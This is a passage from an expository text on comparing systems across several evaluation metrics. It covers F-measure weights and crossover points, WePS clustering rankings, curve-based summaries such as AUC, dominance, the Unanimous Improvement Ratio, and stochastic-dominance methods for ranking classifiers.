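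Lonkar proves that such pairs are possible but doesn't measure how often real systems behave this way. According to Lonkar, combined scores can still rank systems that have already met a minimum standard on each critical metric, but they can't show that a system meets that standard.

### When nothing is hidden

If the metrics rise and fall together, the weights hardly matter. Amigó and colleagues give the example of a 2004 competition in semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The organisers ranked the ten teams by F1, and the results appear in Carreras and Màrquez's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2004 Shared Task* (2004).

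The winning system had the highest precision (72.4) and the highest recall (66.8), so it ranks first under every α. All ten systems beat the organisers' simple rule-based baseline on both metrics. In 35 of the 45 possible pairs of these ten systems, one system dominates the other.

In the remaining 10 pairs, one system has higher precision and the other has higher recall. These include the second- and third-place systems, which have F1 scores of 66.4 and 66.0 and a crossover weight of 0.60. Changing from F1 to F0.5 swaps these two systems and two other adjacent pairs. Changing from F1 to F2 moves the fifth-place system up to third and leaves the rest in the same order. The choice of α therefore affects which system ranks second or third, but not which ranks first.

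## Is one system better, or only set to a different balance?

A system's operating point is the threshold or other setting it runs at, which determines the balance between the metrics. Classifiers A and B from the first section could be a single classifier at two operating points. If lowering A's threshold added 221 objects, 85 of them correct, A would have exactly B's counts. B would still score far higher on F2 and A far higher on F0.5, although the classifier itself would be no better.

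The best operating point depends on the weight α. Selecting another object is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above α × F, which is F1/2 for F1. A classifier that estimates these chances accurately therefore gets its best F with a threshold of α times that best F. If the best F is 0.86, the threshold is 0.69 for α = 0.8 and 0.17 for α = 0.2. If two teams build identical classifiers, and one tunes for F1 while the other tunes for a different weight, the first will usually get the higher F1 score.

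In clustering, a team may get a higher F because its method is better at judging which pages belong together, or only because it stopped merging groups at a point that suits α.

### One ranking at two weights

The task of grouping search results for a name by person comes from a series of evaluation campaigns called WePS (Web People Search). Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine (2007), in *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation*, report the results of the first campaign, which had 16 teams. They ranked the systems by the F of purity and inverse purity at α = 0.5. They also computed F at α = 0.2, because it is easier for a user to skip a few wrong pages in a cluster than to collect one person's pages from many clusters.

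Amigó and colleagues compare the two rankings on the same test data, which they call WePS-1b. The 18 entries include the two trivial outputs, one cluster per page and one cluster for everything. The table shows six of the entries, with the official scores:

| Entry | Purity | Inverse purity | Rank at α = 0.5 (F) | Rank at α = 0.2 (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1 (0.78) | 1 (0.83) |
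| S4 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 4 (0.67) | 14 (0.62) |
| S6 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 6 (0.64) | 4 (0.76) |
| S14 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 15 (0.49) | 9, tied (0.66) |
| One cluster per page | 1.00 | 0.47 | 8 (0.61) | 18 (0.52) |
| One cluster for everything | 0.29 | 1.00 | 17, tied (0.40) | 16 (0.58) |

S4 has the highest purity of the 16 real systems and the lowest inverse purity, so it loses most when the weight moves to inverse purity, and ten systems overtake it. Putting each page in its own cluster beats nine of the 16 systems at α = 0.5 but comes last at α = 0.2.

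Artiles and colleagues wrote that, apart from the trivial outputs, the results at α = 0.2 were not substantially different and that systems generally swapped places only within close pairs. This is true of the top three systems but not of S4. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders of the 16 systems is about 0.68, where 1 would mean the orders were identical.

S1 is first at both weights, but neither weight favours purity. Amigó and colleagues point out that a company offering people search might want a high α, because it could be sued for mixing up the profiles of a doctor and a criminal. Based on the average purity and inverse purity in the table, the output with one cluster per page scores higher than S1 once α passes about 0.72. This is approximate, because the official F scores are averages over names. A company that ranked the entries at α = 0.8 would conclude that it should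 not group pages at all. It might do better to use S1's method and stop merging earlier, but it couldn't tell from the ranking, because each team could submit only one output.

### The test set can act like a weight

The trivial outputs also show how the test set affects the balance. Suppose a search returns N pages about k people, and the person with the most pages has m of them. Putting each page in its own cluster gives a purity of 1 and an inverse purity of k/N. Putting all the pages in one cluster gives a purity of m/N and an inverse purity of 1. At α = 0.5, the first output scores higher whenever there are more people than pages about any one person (k > m).

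In WePS-1b, the average name was shared by about 46 people across 99 pages, and many of those people had only one page. Giving each page its own cluster scored 0.61, while putting all the pages in one cluster scored 0.40. In WePS-2, the next campaign, fewer people had only one page, and the single cluster scored higher, 0.53 to 0.34. The two clustering methods and α were the same in both campaigns, but the crossover weight for the pair, estimated from these results, moved from about 0.3 to about 0.7.

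The WePS-1b scores use purity and inverse purity, while the WePS-2 scores use B-Cubed precision and recall. For each page, B-Cubed precision is the share of pages in its cluster that are about the same person, and B-Cubed recall is the share of that person's pages that are in the cluster. The change of metrics doesn't explain the reversal, at least if each page is about one person. Putting each page in its own cluster gives identical values under both pairs of metrics, and putting all pages in one cluster gives a B-Cubed precision no higher than the purity. The winner on each test set is therefore the same under either pair.

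The paper by Amigó and colleagues gives WePS-1b scores of 0.58 and 0.49 at α = 0.5 in its text, without naming the metrics. Its table of purity and inverse purity results gives 0.61 and 0.40, which match the official results. The scores in the text match the table's scores for α = 0.2 with the two outputs swapped, so they are probably a mistake.

Classifiers have the same problem when the share of positives changes. Soleymani, Granger and Fumera, in *F-Measure Curves*, write precision as

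P = R / (R + λ × FPR)

where λ is the number of negatives per positive and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly selects. If A and B keep their recall and false positive rates while λ changes, their F1 scores are:

| Negatives per positive | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 2.33 (the original test set) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

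B scores better in a clinic where half the patients are ill, but A scores much better in one that screens the general population. The tie between them depended as much on the test set's mix of 300 positives and 700 negatives as on the equal weights.

### Comparing whole curves

A precision–recall curve shows a system's precision and recall at every threshold. If one system's curve is above another's at every level of recall, the first system can match any recall the second reaches, with better precision. With each system at its best threshold, the first therefore has at least as high an F for every α. If the curves cross, each system has better precision at some levels of recall, and which one has the higher F may depend on α.

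Crossing curves seem to be common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a 1998 comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best throughout. That comparison used ROC curves, which plot recall against the false positive rate. On a given test set, a classifier is best throughout on a ROC plot if and only if it is best throughout on a precision-recall plot. Hand adds that researchers often compare a classifier with a slightly modified version of itself, and the two curves are then likely to cross.

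F is hard to read off a precision–recall plot because the points with equal F lie on curved lines. Soleymani and colleagues plot F directly, with α fixed and the share of positives on the horizontal axis. Each threshold has its own curve, and the upper edge of these curves is the best F the classifier can reach at each share of positives. The plot shows where one classifier overtakes another and which threshold to use. Amigó and colleagues instead put α on the horizontal axis, with one curve for each system's output.

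Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale the axes so that the lines of equal F become straight. If π is the share of positives in the test set, the new axes are

precision gain = 1 − (π / (1 − π)) × FP/TP

recall gain = 1 − (π / (1 − π)) × FN/TP

A classifier that selects everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 for any π. With precision gain on the vertical axis, systems with the same F_β lie on a line with slope −β². The slope of the line between any two systems gives the β at which they tie. This β is the crossover weight in another notation. A has a precision gain of 0.974 and a recall gain of 0.769, while B has a precision gain of 0.773 and a recall gain of 0.969. The slope between them is −1, so they tie at β = 1.

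The curve also shows which weights each threshold is best for. In an example by Flach and Kull, one threshold gives the highest F for every β² between 0.32 and 1.04 or, equivalently, every α between 0.49 and 0.76. Someone who only knows that precision matters somewhat more than recall could use that threshold without choosing an exact α.

### Does summarising the curve avoid the choice?

Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold or a weight by reducing the curve to one number, such as the break-even point, the value at which precision and recall are equal. F has the same value there for every α, so choosing that point on the curve replaces choosing the weight. Amigó and colleagues illustrate the effect of that choice with two crossing curves, where one system wins at the break-even point and the other wins where recall is twice precision. Precision equals recall when the system selects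 exactly as many objects as there are positives, and a paralegal who needs to find nearly every relevant document has no reason to stop at that number.

The area under the precision–recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall, so the range from 0 to 0.1 counts as much as the range from 0.8 to 0.9. But the paralegal cares only about high recall, and a web surfer may care only about the first few results.

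Flach and Kull argue for the area under their own curve instead, because it averages on the same harmonic scale as F. They compared the two areas on 886 classification tasks with 30 models each. The rankings had a correlation of 0.95, but the two areas disagreed about the best model in 24% of the tasks and about the top three in 58%.

On the white-clover dataset, logistic regression beat AdaBoost by 0.773 to 0.724 on the ordinary area, but AdaBoost won by 0.714 to 0.687 on the new area. AdaBoost did badly among the objects it ranked highest, and the new area leaves out that part of the curve because recall there is below π. For a user who looks only at the top results, the ordinary area seems the better guide in this case. Flach and Kull prove that the new area corresponds to an average F1 on the rescaled axes, but only if the operating points are spread evenly along a particular scale, so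 it too assumes a weighting.

Researchers have argued most about the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, and computing it requires no threshold or cost. Hand considers a user who knows the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost. For such users, ranking by AUC amounts to averaging this lowest cost over many possible cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. Hand gives an example of two ROC curves with the same AUC of 0.75, where AUC puts a weight of about 0.7 on the two errors being equally serious for one curve and no weight on it for the other. Hand calls this absurd, because the seriousness of an error depends on the problem and not on the classifier. Hand and Christen later made a similar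 complaint about F1.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies one distribution of costs to all classifiers. Hand recommends that researchers choose the distribution to suit the problem, and admits that the default is partly arbitrary. On a small dataset of bank customers, the second of two classifiers has the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first has the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both classifiers are close to useless, so the example shows that a reversal can happen on real data but not that it often matters.

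Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen object, and that every balance between the two errors, taking class sizes into account, is equally likely. The expected cost is then

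(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

for every classifier, so AUC judges them all by the same standard.

They rebut the charge of inconsistency algebraically, and they are right that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not be the best on another. But with a random threshold, even a perfect classifier has an expected cost of 1/4, so random choice is a poor model of a careful user. Treating every balance between the errors as equally likely is also a choice of weights. Flach and colleagues make the same choice in the measure they recommend for users who do pick the best threshold, the area under a cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable cost against the balance between the errors.

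### Making the comparison fair

One fair test is to choose α first, give a reason for the choice, and tune both systems for it. The developers of each system use separate data to find the setting with the highest F at that α. The evaluator then scores both systems on the test set at those settings.

The setting must be tuned on separate data, because choosing it on the test set can raise the score a lot. Liu, Lu and Xu give an example from WePS-2 in *High Performance Clustering for Web Person Name Disambiguation Using Topic Capturing*. The organisers ran a standard clustering method on simple word features and gave it the best threshold for each name in advance. It scored an F of 0.85, while the three best entrants scored 0.82, 0.81 and 0.81, even though the winner also used outside data from Google.

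The separate data also need to resemble the test data. In the first WePS campaign, the average name referred to about 11 people in the training data and 46 in the test data. Artiles and colleagues warned that this could mislead teams that tuned their thresholds on the training data. Such teams would probably merge too much on the test data. Fifteen of the 16 systems did have higher inverse purity than purity, although some teams may have intended that.

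The other fair test is to fix one metric and compare systems on the other. A clinic that needs to find 93% of cases could lower classifier A's threshold until A finds 280 of the 300 patients, as B does, and then count A's false positives. If A has fewer than B's 148, it is better at that level of recall. If it also has 148, the two are equal at that level, and the original difference came from the threshold. This test doesn't need α, but someone has to choose the level of recall, and if the curves cross, the better system may be different at another level.

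Both tests require systems with adjustable settings. If users can't change the threshold, it is part of what they are getting. Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of filtering evaluation metrics based on formal constraints*, evaluate only the final yes-or-no decisions because a system that ranks documents well can still classify them badly if its threshold is wrong. A buyer choosing between two finished products should compare them as delivered, using a weight that suits the buyer and test data with a realistic share of positives.

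## What can be concluded without choosing any weight?

One system dominates another if it is no worse on any metric and better on at least one. In that case, no choice of α can put the other system ahead. The same is true for any number of metrics and for every monotone combined score, one that never falls when one metric rises and the others stay the same. The weighted arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all monotone.

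To prove this, suppose system A dominates system B. Replace B's results with A's, one metric at a time. Each replacement raises a metric or leaves it unchanged, so a monotone score never falls. After the last replacement the results are A's, so A scores at least as high as B.

The converse also holds. If A is worse than B on any metric, some weighting puts B ahead. Let L be A's loss on that metric and G its largest gain on any other. Give weight w to the metric on which A loses, and share the remaining 1 − w among the others. Under the weighted arithmetic mean, A's lead over B is then at most

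(1 − w)G − wL

which is negative as soon as w is above G / (G + L). Classifier A from the first section has 0.288 more precision than classifier B and 0.283 less recall, so B wins once recall has more than 50.4% of the weight. For the F-measure, the same argument works with differences in 1/P and 1/R.

Dominance is therefore the only result that holds under every weighting. But A can fail to dominate B and still win under almost every weighting. If A has 0.3 more precision than B and 0.001 less recall, for example, B wins only when recall has more than about 99.7% of the weight.

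How often one system dominates another depends on the task. In the 2004 semantic role labelling competition, one system dominated the other in 35 of 45 pairs. Amigó and colleagues found this in only 28 of 153 pairs among the 18 entries in WePS-1b, the test set for grouping web pages by person. One of those entries is a trivial output that puts each page in its own cluster, and it accounts for 17 of the other 125 pairs. It has perfect purity but the lowest inverse purity, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any other entry.

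### Why a complete ranking needs weights

Amigó and colleagues use three systems to show why dominance can't produce a complete ranking:

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 |

X dominates Z, but Y is not comparable with either of them. Two systems can't be called tied just because neither dominates the other. If they could, X would tie with Y and Y with Z, so X and Z should tie as well, but X is better than Z on both metrics.

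Placing Y anywhere else in the ranking requires choosing a weight. If the metrics are precision and recall, the F-measure ranks Y last when α is below 0.33, second when α is between 0.33 and 0.6, and first when α is above 0.6.

Amigó and colleagues set two requirements for a rule that decides when one system is at least as good as another. The rule must accept every pair in which the first system is at least as good on all metrics, and it must never contradict any ordering that meets Van Rijsbergen's conditions from conjoint measurement. If a rule also accepted a pair in which the first system loses on some metric, it would contradict a weighted sum with enough weight on that metric, which meets Van Rijsbergen's conditions and puts the second system ahead. The only rule that meets both requirements is therefore "at least as good on every metric", which leaves some pairs unranked.

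They conclude that no ranking of systems can be independent of the weights. This is true of any method that must rank whatever systems it is given. A particular set of systems can still have a ranking that everyone must accept, if one system in every pair dominates the other.

### Counting test cases

Dominance on average scores is a yes-or-no matter, and a very small difference can decide it. Amigó and colleagues proposed a graded alternative, the Unanimous Improvement Ratio (UIR), at a workshop in 2009. It applies the comparison to each test case separately:

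UIR(A, B) = (cases where A is at least as good as B on every metric − cases where B is at least as good as A on every metric) / all cases

UIR runs from −1 to 1, and swapping the two systems changes only its sign. Amigó and colleagues illustrate it with ten test cases:

| Test case | Precision, A | Precision, B | Recall, A | Recall, B | At least as good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A and B |
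| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A and B |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | neither |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | neither |

A is at least as good as B in six cases and B is at least as good as A in four, so UIR is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. Cases 1 and 2 are exact ties, which count once for each system and cancel. Subtracting B's two outright wins from A's four therefore gives the same numerator.

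Ties and conflicts both count in the denominator, which pulls UIR towards zero. A UIR of 0 can describe two identical systems, two systems that trade precision for recall in every case, or two systems that each dominate in half the cases. Because these situations are so different, the three counts behind a UIR are worth reporting alongside it.

On average scores, A dominates B in this example, with a precision of 0.44 against 0.43 and a recall of 0.43 against 0.41. Case by case, it dominates in only four out of ten. The distinction matters because many researchers compute F for each test case and then average the F scores. Consider a made-up example with two test cases:

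| | Precision and recall, case 1 | Precision and recall, case 2 | Average precision and recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.18 |
| System B | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 |

A dominates B on the averages but has a far lower mean F1. Neither system dominates in either test case, so UIR is 0. Dominance on the averages guarantees a lead only for scores computed from those averages and for weighted arithmetic means, where the order of averaging makes no difference. A system that dominates in every test case is ahead whether the metrics are combined before or after averaging.

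### A large gain in F1 can still depend on the weight

Large gains in F1 can depend on α, not only small ones. Amigó and colleagues checked this on the 153 system pairs from WePS-1b, which they divided in two ways. The first division separates pairs in which the same system has the higher F at every α from those in which the winner changes. The second uses the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the differences across test cases lean consistently in one direction. A change is concordant if at least one metric improves significantly and neither gets significantly worse, and opposite if one improves significantly and the other gets significantly worse.

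| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | Mean difference in F1 | Mean UIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner at every α | 28 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Winner changes with α | 125 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Significant concordant changes | 53 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Significant opposite changes | 89 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| No significant change | 11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The mean difference in F1 was slightly larger when the winner depended on the weight α than when it didn't. It was also larger when the two metrics moved in opposite directions than when they moved in the same direction. On this task, a reader could not tell from the size of an F1 gain whether it would survive a change of weights.

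The useful finding is that F1 doesn't separate the groups at all. The UIR column is less surprising. UIR should be high when both metrics improve on average, because it counts the cases in which no metric gets worse.

Amigó and colleagues also examined pairs of systems on which F1 and UIR disagreed. System S8 had a modestly higher F1 than S12 (0.61 to 0.53), but UIR was high because S8 made small, consistent gains on both purity and inverse purity. System S1 had a much higher F1 than S15 (0.78 to 0.48), but UIR was low because in most test cases S1 had much higher purity and slightly lower inverse purity, so neither system was better on both metrics.

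They present the low UIR as a warning that S1's lead depends on the weights. In principle it does, but in their own rankings S1 still leads S15 by 0.83 to 0.66 at α = 0.2, where inverse purity has four times the weight of purity. Few users would want a weight extreme enough to put S15 ahead. UIR counts a slight loss on one metric the same as a large one, so a fairly safe result can look fragile.

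### Where the threshold of 0.25 comes from

Amigó and colleagues suggest calling an improvement robust if UIR is at least 0.25. They wanted a threshold that some pairs would pass and others would fail, and they ruled out 0.75 because no pair would reach it in practice. At 0.25, about 30% of the system pairs passed. Of the pairs that passed:

- 80% had significant concordant changes and 4% had significant opposite changes;
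- 94% had a higher F1 for the system that UIR favoured;
- about half had a higher F at every α.

For about half the pairs above the threshold, some α still reverses the result. For example, S6 and S10 had a UIR of 0.32, but S10 had the higher F for α above 0.8. "Robust" here means that one system wins over a wide range of weights, so a company that cares almost entirely about purity could still choose the wrong system.

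The threshold also becomes stricter as the test set grows. Suppose two systems are equally good, the two metrics are independent and there are no ties. Each system then dominates in a quarter of the cases on average. UIR reaches 0.25 in one direction or the other by chance about 5% of the time with 30 test cases, and less than 0.1% of the time with 100. Amigó and colleagues call the threshold a rule of thumb and say that it needs adjusting for other clustering tasks. A confidence interval for UIR would remove the need for a fixed threshold.

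Amigó and colleagues applied the threshold of 0.25 to the results of WePS-2, where the top three entries had almost the same F. For each of the 20 entries, including three simple baselines, they looked for the entry with the largest UIR over it, counting only UIRs of at least 0.25. This was the WePS-2 winner for ten entries, and the second- and third-placed systems for one each. They take this as strong evidence that the winner was the best system. But the winner did not reach a UIR of 0.25 against the third-placed system, so the count overstates the evidence for choosing between those two. No entry reached 0.25 against the trivial output that puts everything in one cluster, even though that output's F was only 0.53, because no entry can exceed its recall.

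### Does a high UIR predict replication?

A result that depends on the weights may also depend on the test set, as when the two trivial outputs changed places between WePS-1b and WePS-2. Amigó and colleagues therefore tested whether UIR on one test set predicts which results hold on others. They built four clustering systems by combining either single-word or word-pair features with one of two rules for merging clusters. They ran each system with 20 stopping points, which gave 80 variants and 3,160 pairs of variants, and scored every variant on the WePS-1a, WePS-1b and WePS-2 test sets.

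Only 18% of the pairs had the same winner by F1 on all three test sets. If the winner on each test set had been chosen by a coin toss, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. Agreement below that level suggests that winning on one test set tended to go with losing on another.

Amigó and colleagues then took each test set in turn as the starting point. For each of many thresholds, they selected the pairs of systems in which one led by more than the threshold, measured by UIR or by the difference in F1, and counted how many of those leads held on all three sets. UIR was the better predictor of whether a lead would hold, whichever set they started from. The largest F1 gains were especially unreliable, which suggests that they often came from peculiarities of the test set.

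They also tried a version of UIR that takes the size of differences into account. It assumes the differences between two systems follow a two-dimensional normal distribution and uses that distribution to estimate how often each system dominates. Its predictions were usually better than those from F1 but no better than those from simple counting, and at moderate recall they were generally worse. Large differences were misleading on this task, so ignoring their size may have helped.

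This is the best evidence for UIR, but the choice of pairs favoured it. Many pairs were the same method at two stopping points, which differ mainly in their balance between metrics. For such pairs, changing the test set acts much like changing the weights, and UIR measures sensitivity to weights. A difference between two carefully tuned methods might fail to replicate for reasons that UIR doesn't detect. All the experiments used one task, and independent tests of UIR on other tasks are hard to find.

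### What UIR can't do

UIR ignores the size of differences. If A beats B by 0.001 on both metrics in nine test cases and loses by 0.5 on both in the tenth, UIR is 0.8 in A's favour, although B is far better on average.

UIR is not transitive either, as Amigó and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't produce a ranking. Suppose both metrics order three systems A, B, C in one test case, B, C, A in a second and C, A, B in a third. A dominates B in two cases and B dominates A in one, so A has a UIR of 0.33 over B. By the same count, B has 0.33 over C, and C has 0.33 over A. All three pass the threshold of 0.25, but they form a circle. Similar circles occur in real data when each metric counts as one vote. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 51 of the 57 subjects of a language-model benchmark.

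The number of metrics is a more serious obstacle, because dominance becomes rare as metrics are added. Suppose there is no real difference between two systems, the m metrics are independent and there are no ties. A given system wins on all of them with probability 2^(−m), and there are two systems, so one of them dominates in

2 × 2^(−m) = 2^(1−m)

of the test cases. That is 50% for two metrics, 25% for three and about 0.4% for nine.

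Real differences also become harder to detect as metrics are added. If A beats B on each of two independent metrics in 80% of test cases, UIR is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. With nine such metrics, UIR is 0.8⁹ − 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.13, which is below the threshold even though A is clearly the better system. In practice, metrics are usually correlated, which reduces the problem.

If one system dominates another, adding a metric can end that dominance but never reverse it. A developer whose system loses on every published metric can therefore keep it from being dominated by adding one on which it wins. Testing for dominance requires no weights, but someone still has to decide which metrics belong in the comparison.

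### Partial rankings

A partial ranking orders some pairs of systems and leaves the rest as "not comparable". In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared three optimizers, which are algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, on eight test problems. They used two metrics, the lowest error reached within a time limit and the time needed to reach a given error. If one optimizer was better on one metric and worse on the other, they recorded the pair as not comparable. They produced a partial ranking for each problem and studied these rankings without merging them.

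Rodemann and Blocher computed a depth for each of the eight partial rankings to find out which were typical. Depth extends the idea of a median from numbers to rankings. The most central ranking had a depth of 0.65 and was the only one that more than one problem produced. The least central had a depth of 0.29. It came from a network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where the plainest optimizer beat two refinements of itself. Rodemann and Blocher suspect the network's older design is the reason. An average over the eight problems would have hidden this exception, which someone who still uses such networks would want to know about.

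This method describes how the comparisons vary but does not determine whether one system is better overall. Researchers have tried to determine this using generalized stochastic dominance, also without weights.

### Requiring every reasonable score to agree

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, consider all the combined scores that a reasonable user might have, which they call utility functions. A utility function has to meet two conditions:

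- If one result is at least as good as another on every metric, its utility is at least as high.
- If one improvement is at least as large as another on every metric, it adds at least as much utility.

The second condition uses only metrics whose differences are meaningful, such as accuracy. For a rating from 1 to 5, a user may know only that 4 is better than 3, in which case only the order counts. System A dominates B in the generalized sense if A's mean utility over the test cases is at least as high as B's for every utility function that meets the conditions. Ordinary stochastic dominance, an older idea from statistics, uses only the first condition.

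A computer can check this without listing the functions, by using linear programming to find the permitted utility function least favourable to A. If A is not behind under that function, A dominates.

The second condition allows only weighted sums if differences on every metric are meaningful and scores can take any value from 0 to 1, because equal steps on a metric must then add equal utility wherever they occur. In that case, generalized stochastic dominance is the same as dominance on average scores.

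F1 breaks the condition because it gives a point of recall more value when recall is low. In the made-up example with two test cases, A would dominate B over the full range of scores, even though A's mean F1 is 0.18 and B's is 0.45. The method therefore requires no choice of weights, but it rules out decreasing marginal effectiveness, which Van Rijsbergen considered essential. In a limited sample, the condition applies only to results that occurred, so more utility functions qualify and fewer pairs are comparable.

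Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 16 public datasets using accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, and the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities. Gradient-boosted trees dominated all seven other methods in this sample. Random forests and boosted stumps (an ensemble of very small trees) shared second place, and neither dominated the other. Ordinary stochastic dominance, by contrast, could order only two of the 28 pairs.

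The method has a threshold δ, the smallest difference in utility that a user would notice. Raising δ rules out utility functions under which an improvement is worth almost nothing, so it limits the weights slightly and makes more pairs comparable. Even at the highest possible δ, two pairs remained incomparable: random forests with boosted stumps, and two similar linear models with each other.

Sixteen datasets were too few to support many firm conclusions. With δ = 0, no difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Raising δ to 0.00001 made the tests more sensitive, and all seven other methods then beat a single decision tree at the 5% level without that correction.

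### The systems that nobody can rule out

When not every pair is comparable, the natural output is a list of the systems that no other system dominates. If the comparison is made dataset by dataset, people call this list the Pareto front. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, propose a shorter list that uses generalized stochastic dominance instead. They illustrate the difference with the accuracy and training speed of three classifiers on four datasets:

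| Dataset | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 dominates C1 on every dataset, so C1 can be ruled out. C3 beats C2 on datasets 1 and 2 but loses to it on datasets 3 and 4, so both are on the Pareto front and the UIR between them is 0.

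If we ignore which dataset each result came from, C2 and C3 each have one result of 0.75 and slow, one of 0.85 and fast, and one of 0.91 and fast. The remaining result is slow for both, but it is 0.99 for C3 and 0.96 for C2. C3 therefore dominates C2 in the generalized sense, and it is the only classifier left on the shorter list.

This is reasonable if the four datasets are a random sample and the user's next problem could resemble any of them, but it is bad advice for a user whose problem resembles dataset 4, where C2 has an accuracy of 0.96 and C3 has 0.75. UIR retains the information about which results belong to the same test case, so it would at least show the disagreement.

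The shorter list can exclude many methods that the Pareto front keeps. Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform where users share results. They used accuracy, training time and prediction time, and treated the two times as ordered categories because times depend on the computer. The Pareto front contained all seven classifiers, so it ruled out none. The shorter list contained three: random forests, single decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an object based on similar ones.

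In this analysis, a single decision tree dominates XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Jansen and colleagues say this is unexpected at first glance but confirmed by the underlying results. They also warn that users upload runs with varying settings, which makes OpenML's results less representative. The ranking may therefore reflect those runs more than what each method can do when tuned well.

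They add a significance test for whether a system belongs on the list, and a check of how many datasets could be unrepresentative without changing the answer. For example, they tested support vector machines, another kind of classifier, against each of the other six. For four of the six, they could reject the hypothesis that the rival dominates support vector machines, even if up to 7 of the 80 datasets came from an arbitrary source. They could not reject it for single decision trees or logistic regression.

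Jansen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for checking whether a new system might improve on existing ones, and say that it often won't identify a single best system. On another 62 datasets, they compared a recently proposed classifier with five established ones on accuracy and resistance to noise, and could not rule out that an established classifier dominates the new one. This result is useful for judging a developer's claim of progress, although it doesn't prove that the new classifier is worse.

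Few researchers use methods of this kind. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers on text generation and found that 88.0% of those from 2024 reported several metrics separately, while 7.6% evaluated them jointly. They then applied the shorter list to passages written by people and by a language model. The model continued 50 prompts using five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing the next word. The metrics were an automatic quality score called Q*Text and ratings from two human judges.

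The human passages had the highest average on all three metrics, but the test established only the much weaker claim that none of the five strategies dominates human writing. Even that result would lose its significance if more than one of the 50 prompts were unrepresentative. The judges were two of the paper's authors, although they did not know which passages came from the model.

Comparing the three final metrics requires no weights, but one of them, the automatic score Q*Text, is itself a weighted mean of three other metrics: how predictable the text is, how well it fits the prompt and how varied its wording is. Q*Text also penalises extreme values, so it may not be monotone, meaning that it may fall when one of its component metrics rises.

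## How do you test a comparison over a range of weights?

Dominance requires system A to beat system B under every possible weighting, which is more than most users need. A clinic may know that recall matters more than precision without knowing how much more. It then needs to know whether A beats B under every weighting that gives recall more weight.

With two metrics, you only need to check whether the crossover weight lies inside the clinic's range. With three or more metrics, the systems tie at infinitely many weightings, so there is no single crossover weight. For weighted averages, however, checking a few extreme weightings is enough.

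### The corner check

Let dᵢ be A's result on metric i minus B's, and let wᵢ be the weight on that metric. Under a weighted arithmetic mean of m metrics, A's lead over B is

lead = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_m d_m

The lead is linear in the weights, so moving a fixed amount of weight from one metric to another always changes the lead by the same amount. With three metrics and no restrictions, the possible weightings form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one metric. Restrictions such as "at least 0.2 on each metric" leave a smaller region with its own corners.

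Every weighting in the region is a mixture of its corners, and the lead there is the same mixture of the leads at the corners. If A leads at every corner, it therefore leads everywhere in the region. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the range of weights that users could reasonably defend, preferably before seeing any results.
2. Subtract B's result from A's on each metric.
3. Find the corners of the range.
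4. Compute A's lead at each corner.
5. If A leads at every corner, report that it wins throughout the range. If the signs differ, report which weights favour which system.

Suppose A is 6 points better than B on metric 1, 2 points better on metric 2 and 5 points worse on metric 3. With equal weights, A leads by (6 + 2 − 5) / 3 = 1 point. The corner check gives different answers for different ranges:

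| Range of weights | Corners (weights on metrics 1, 2, 3) | A's lead at each corner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
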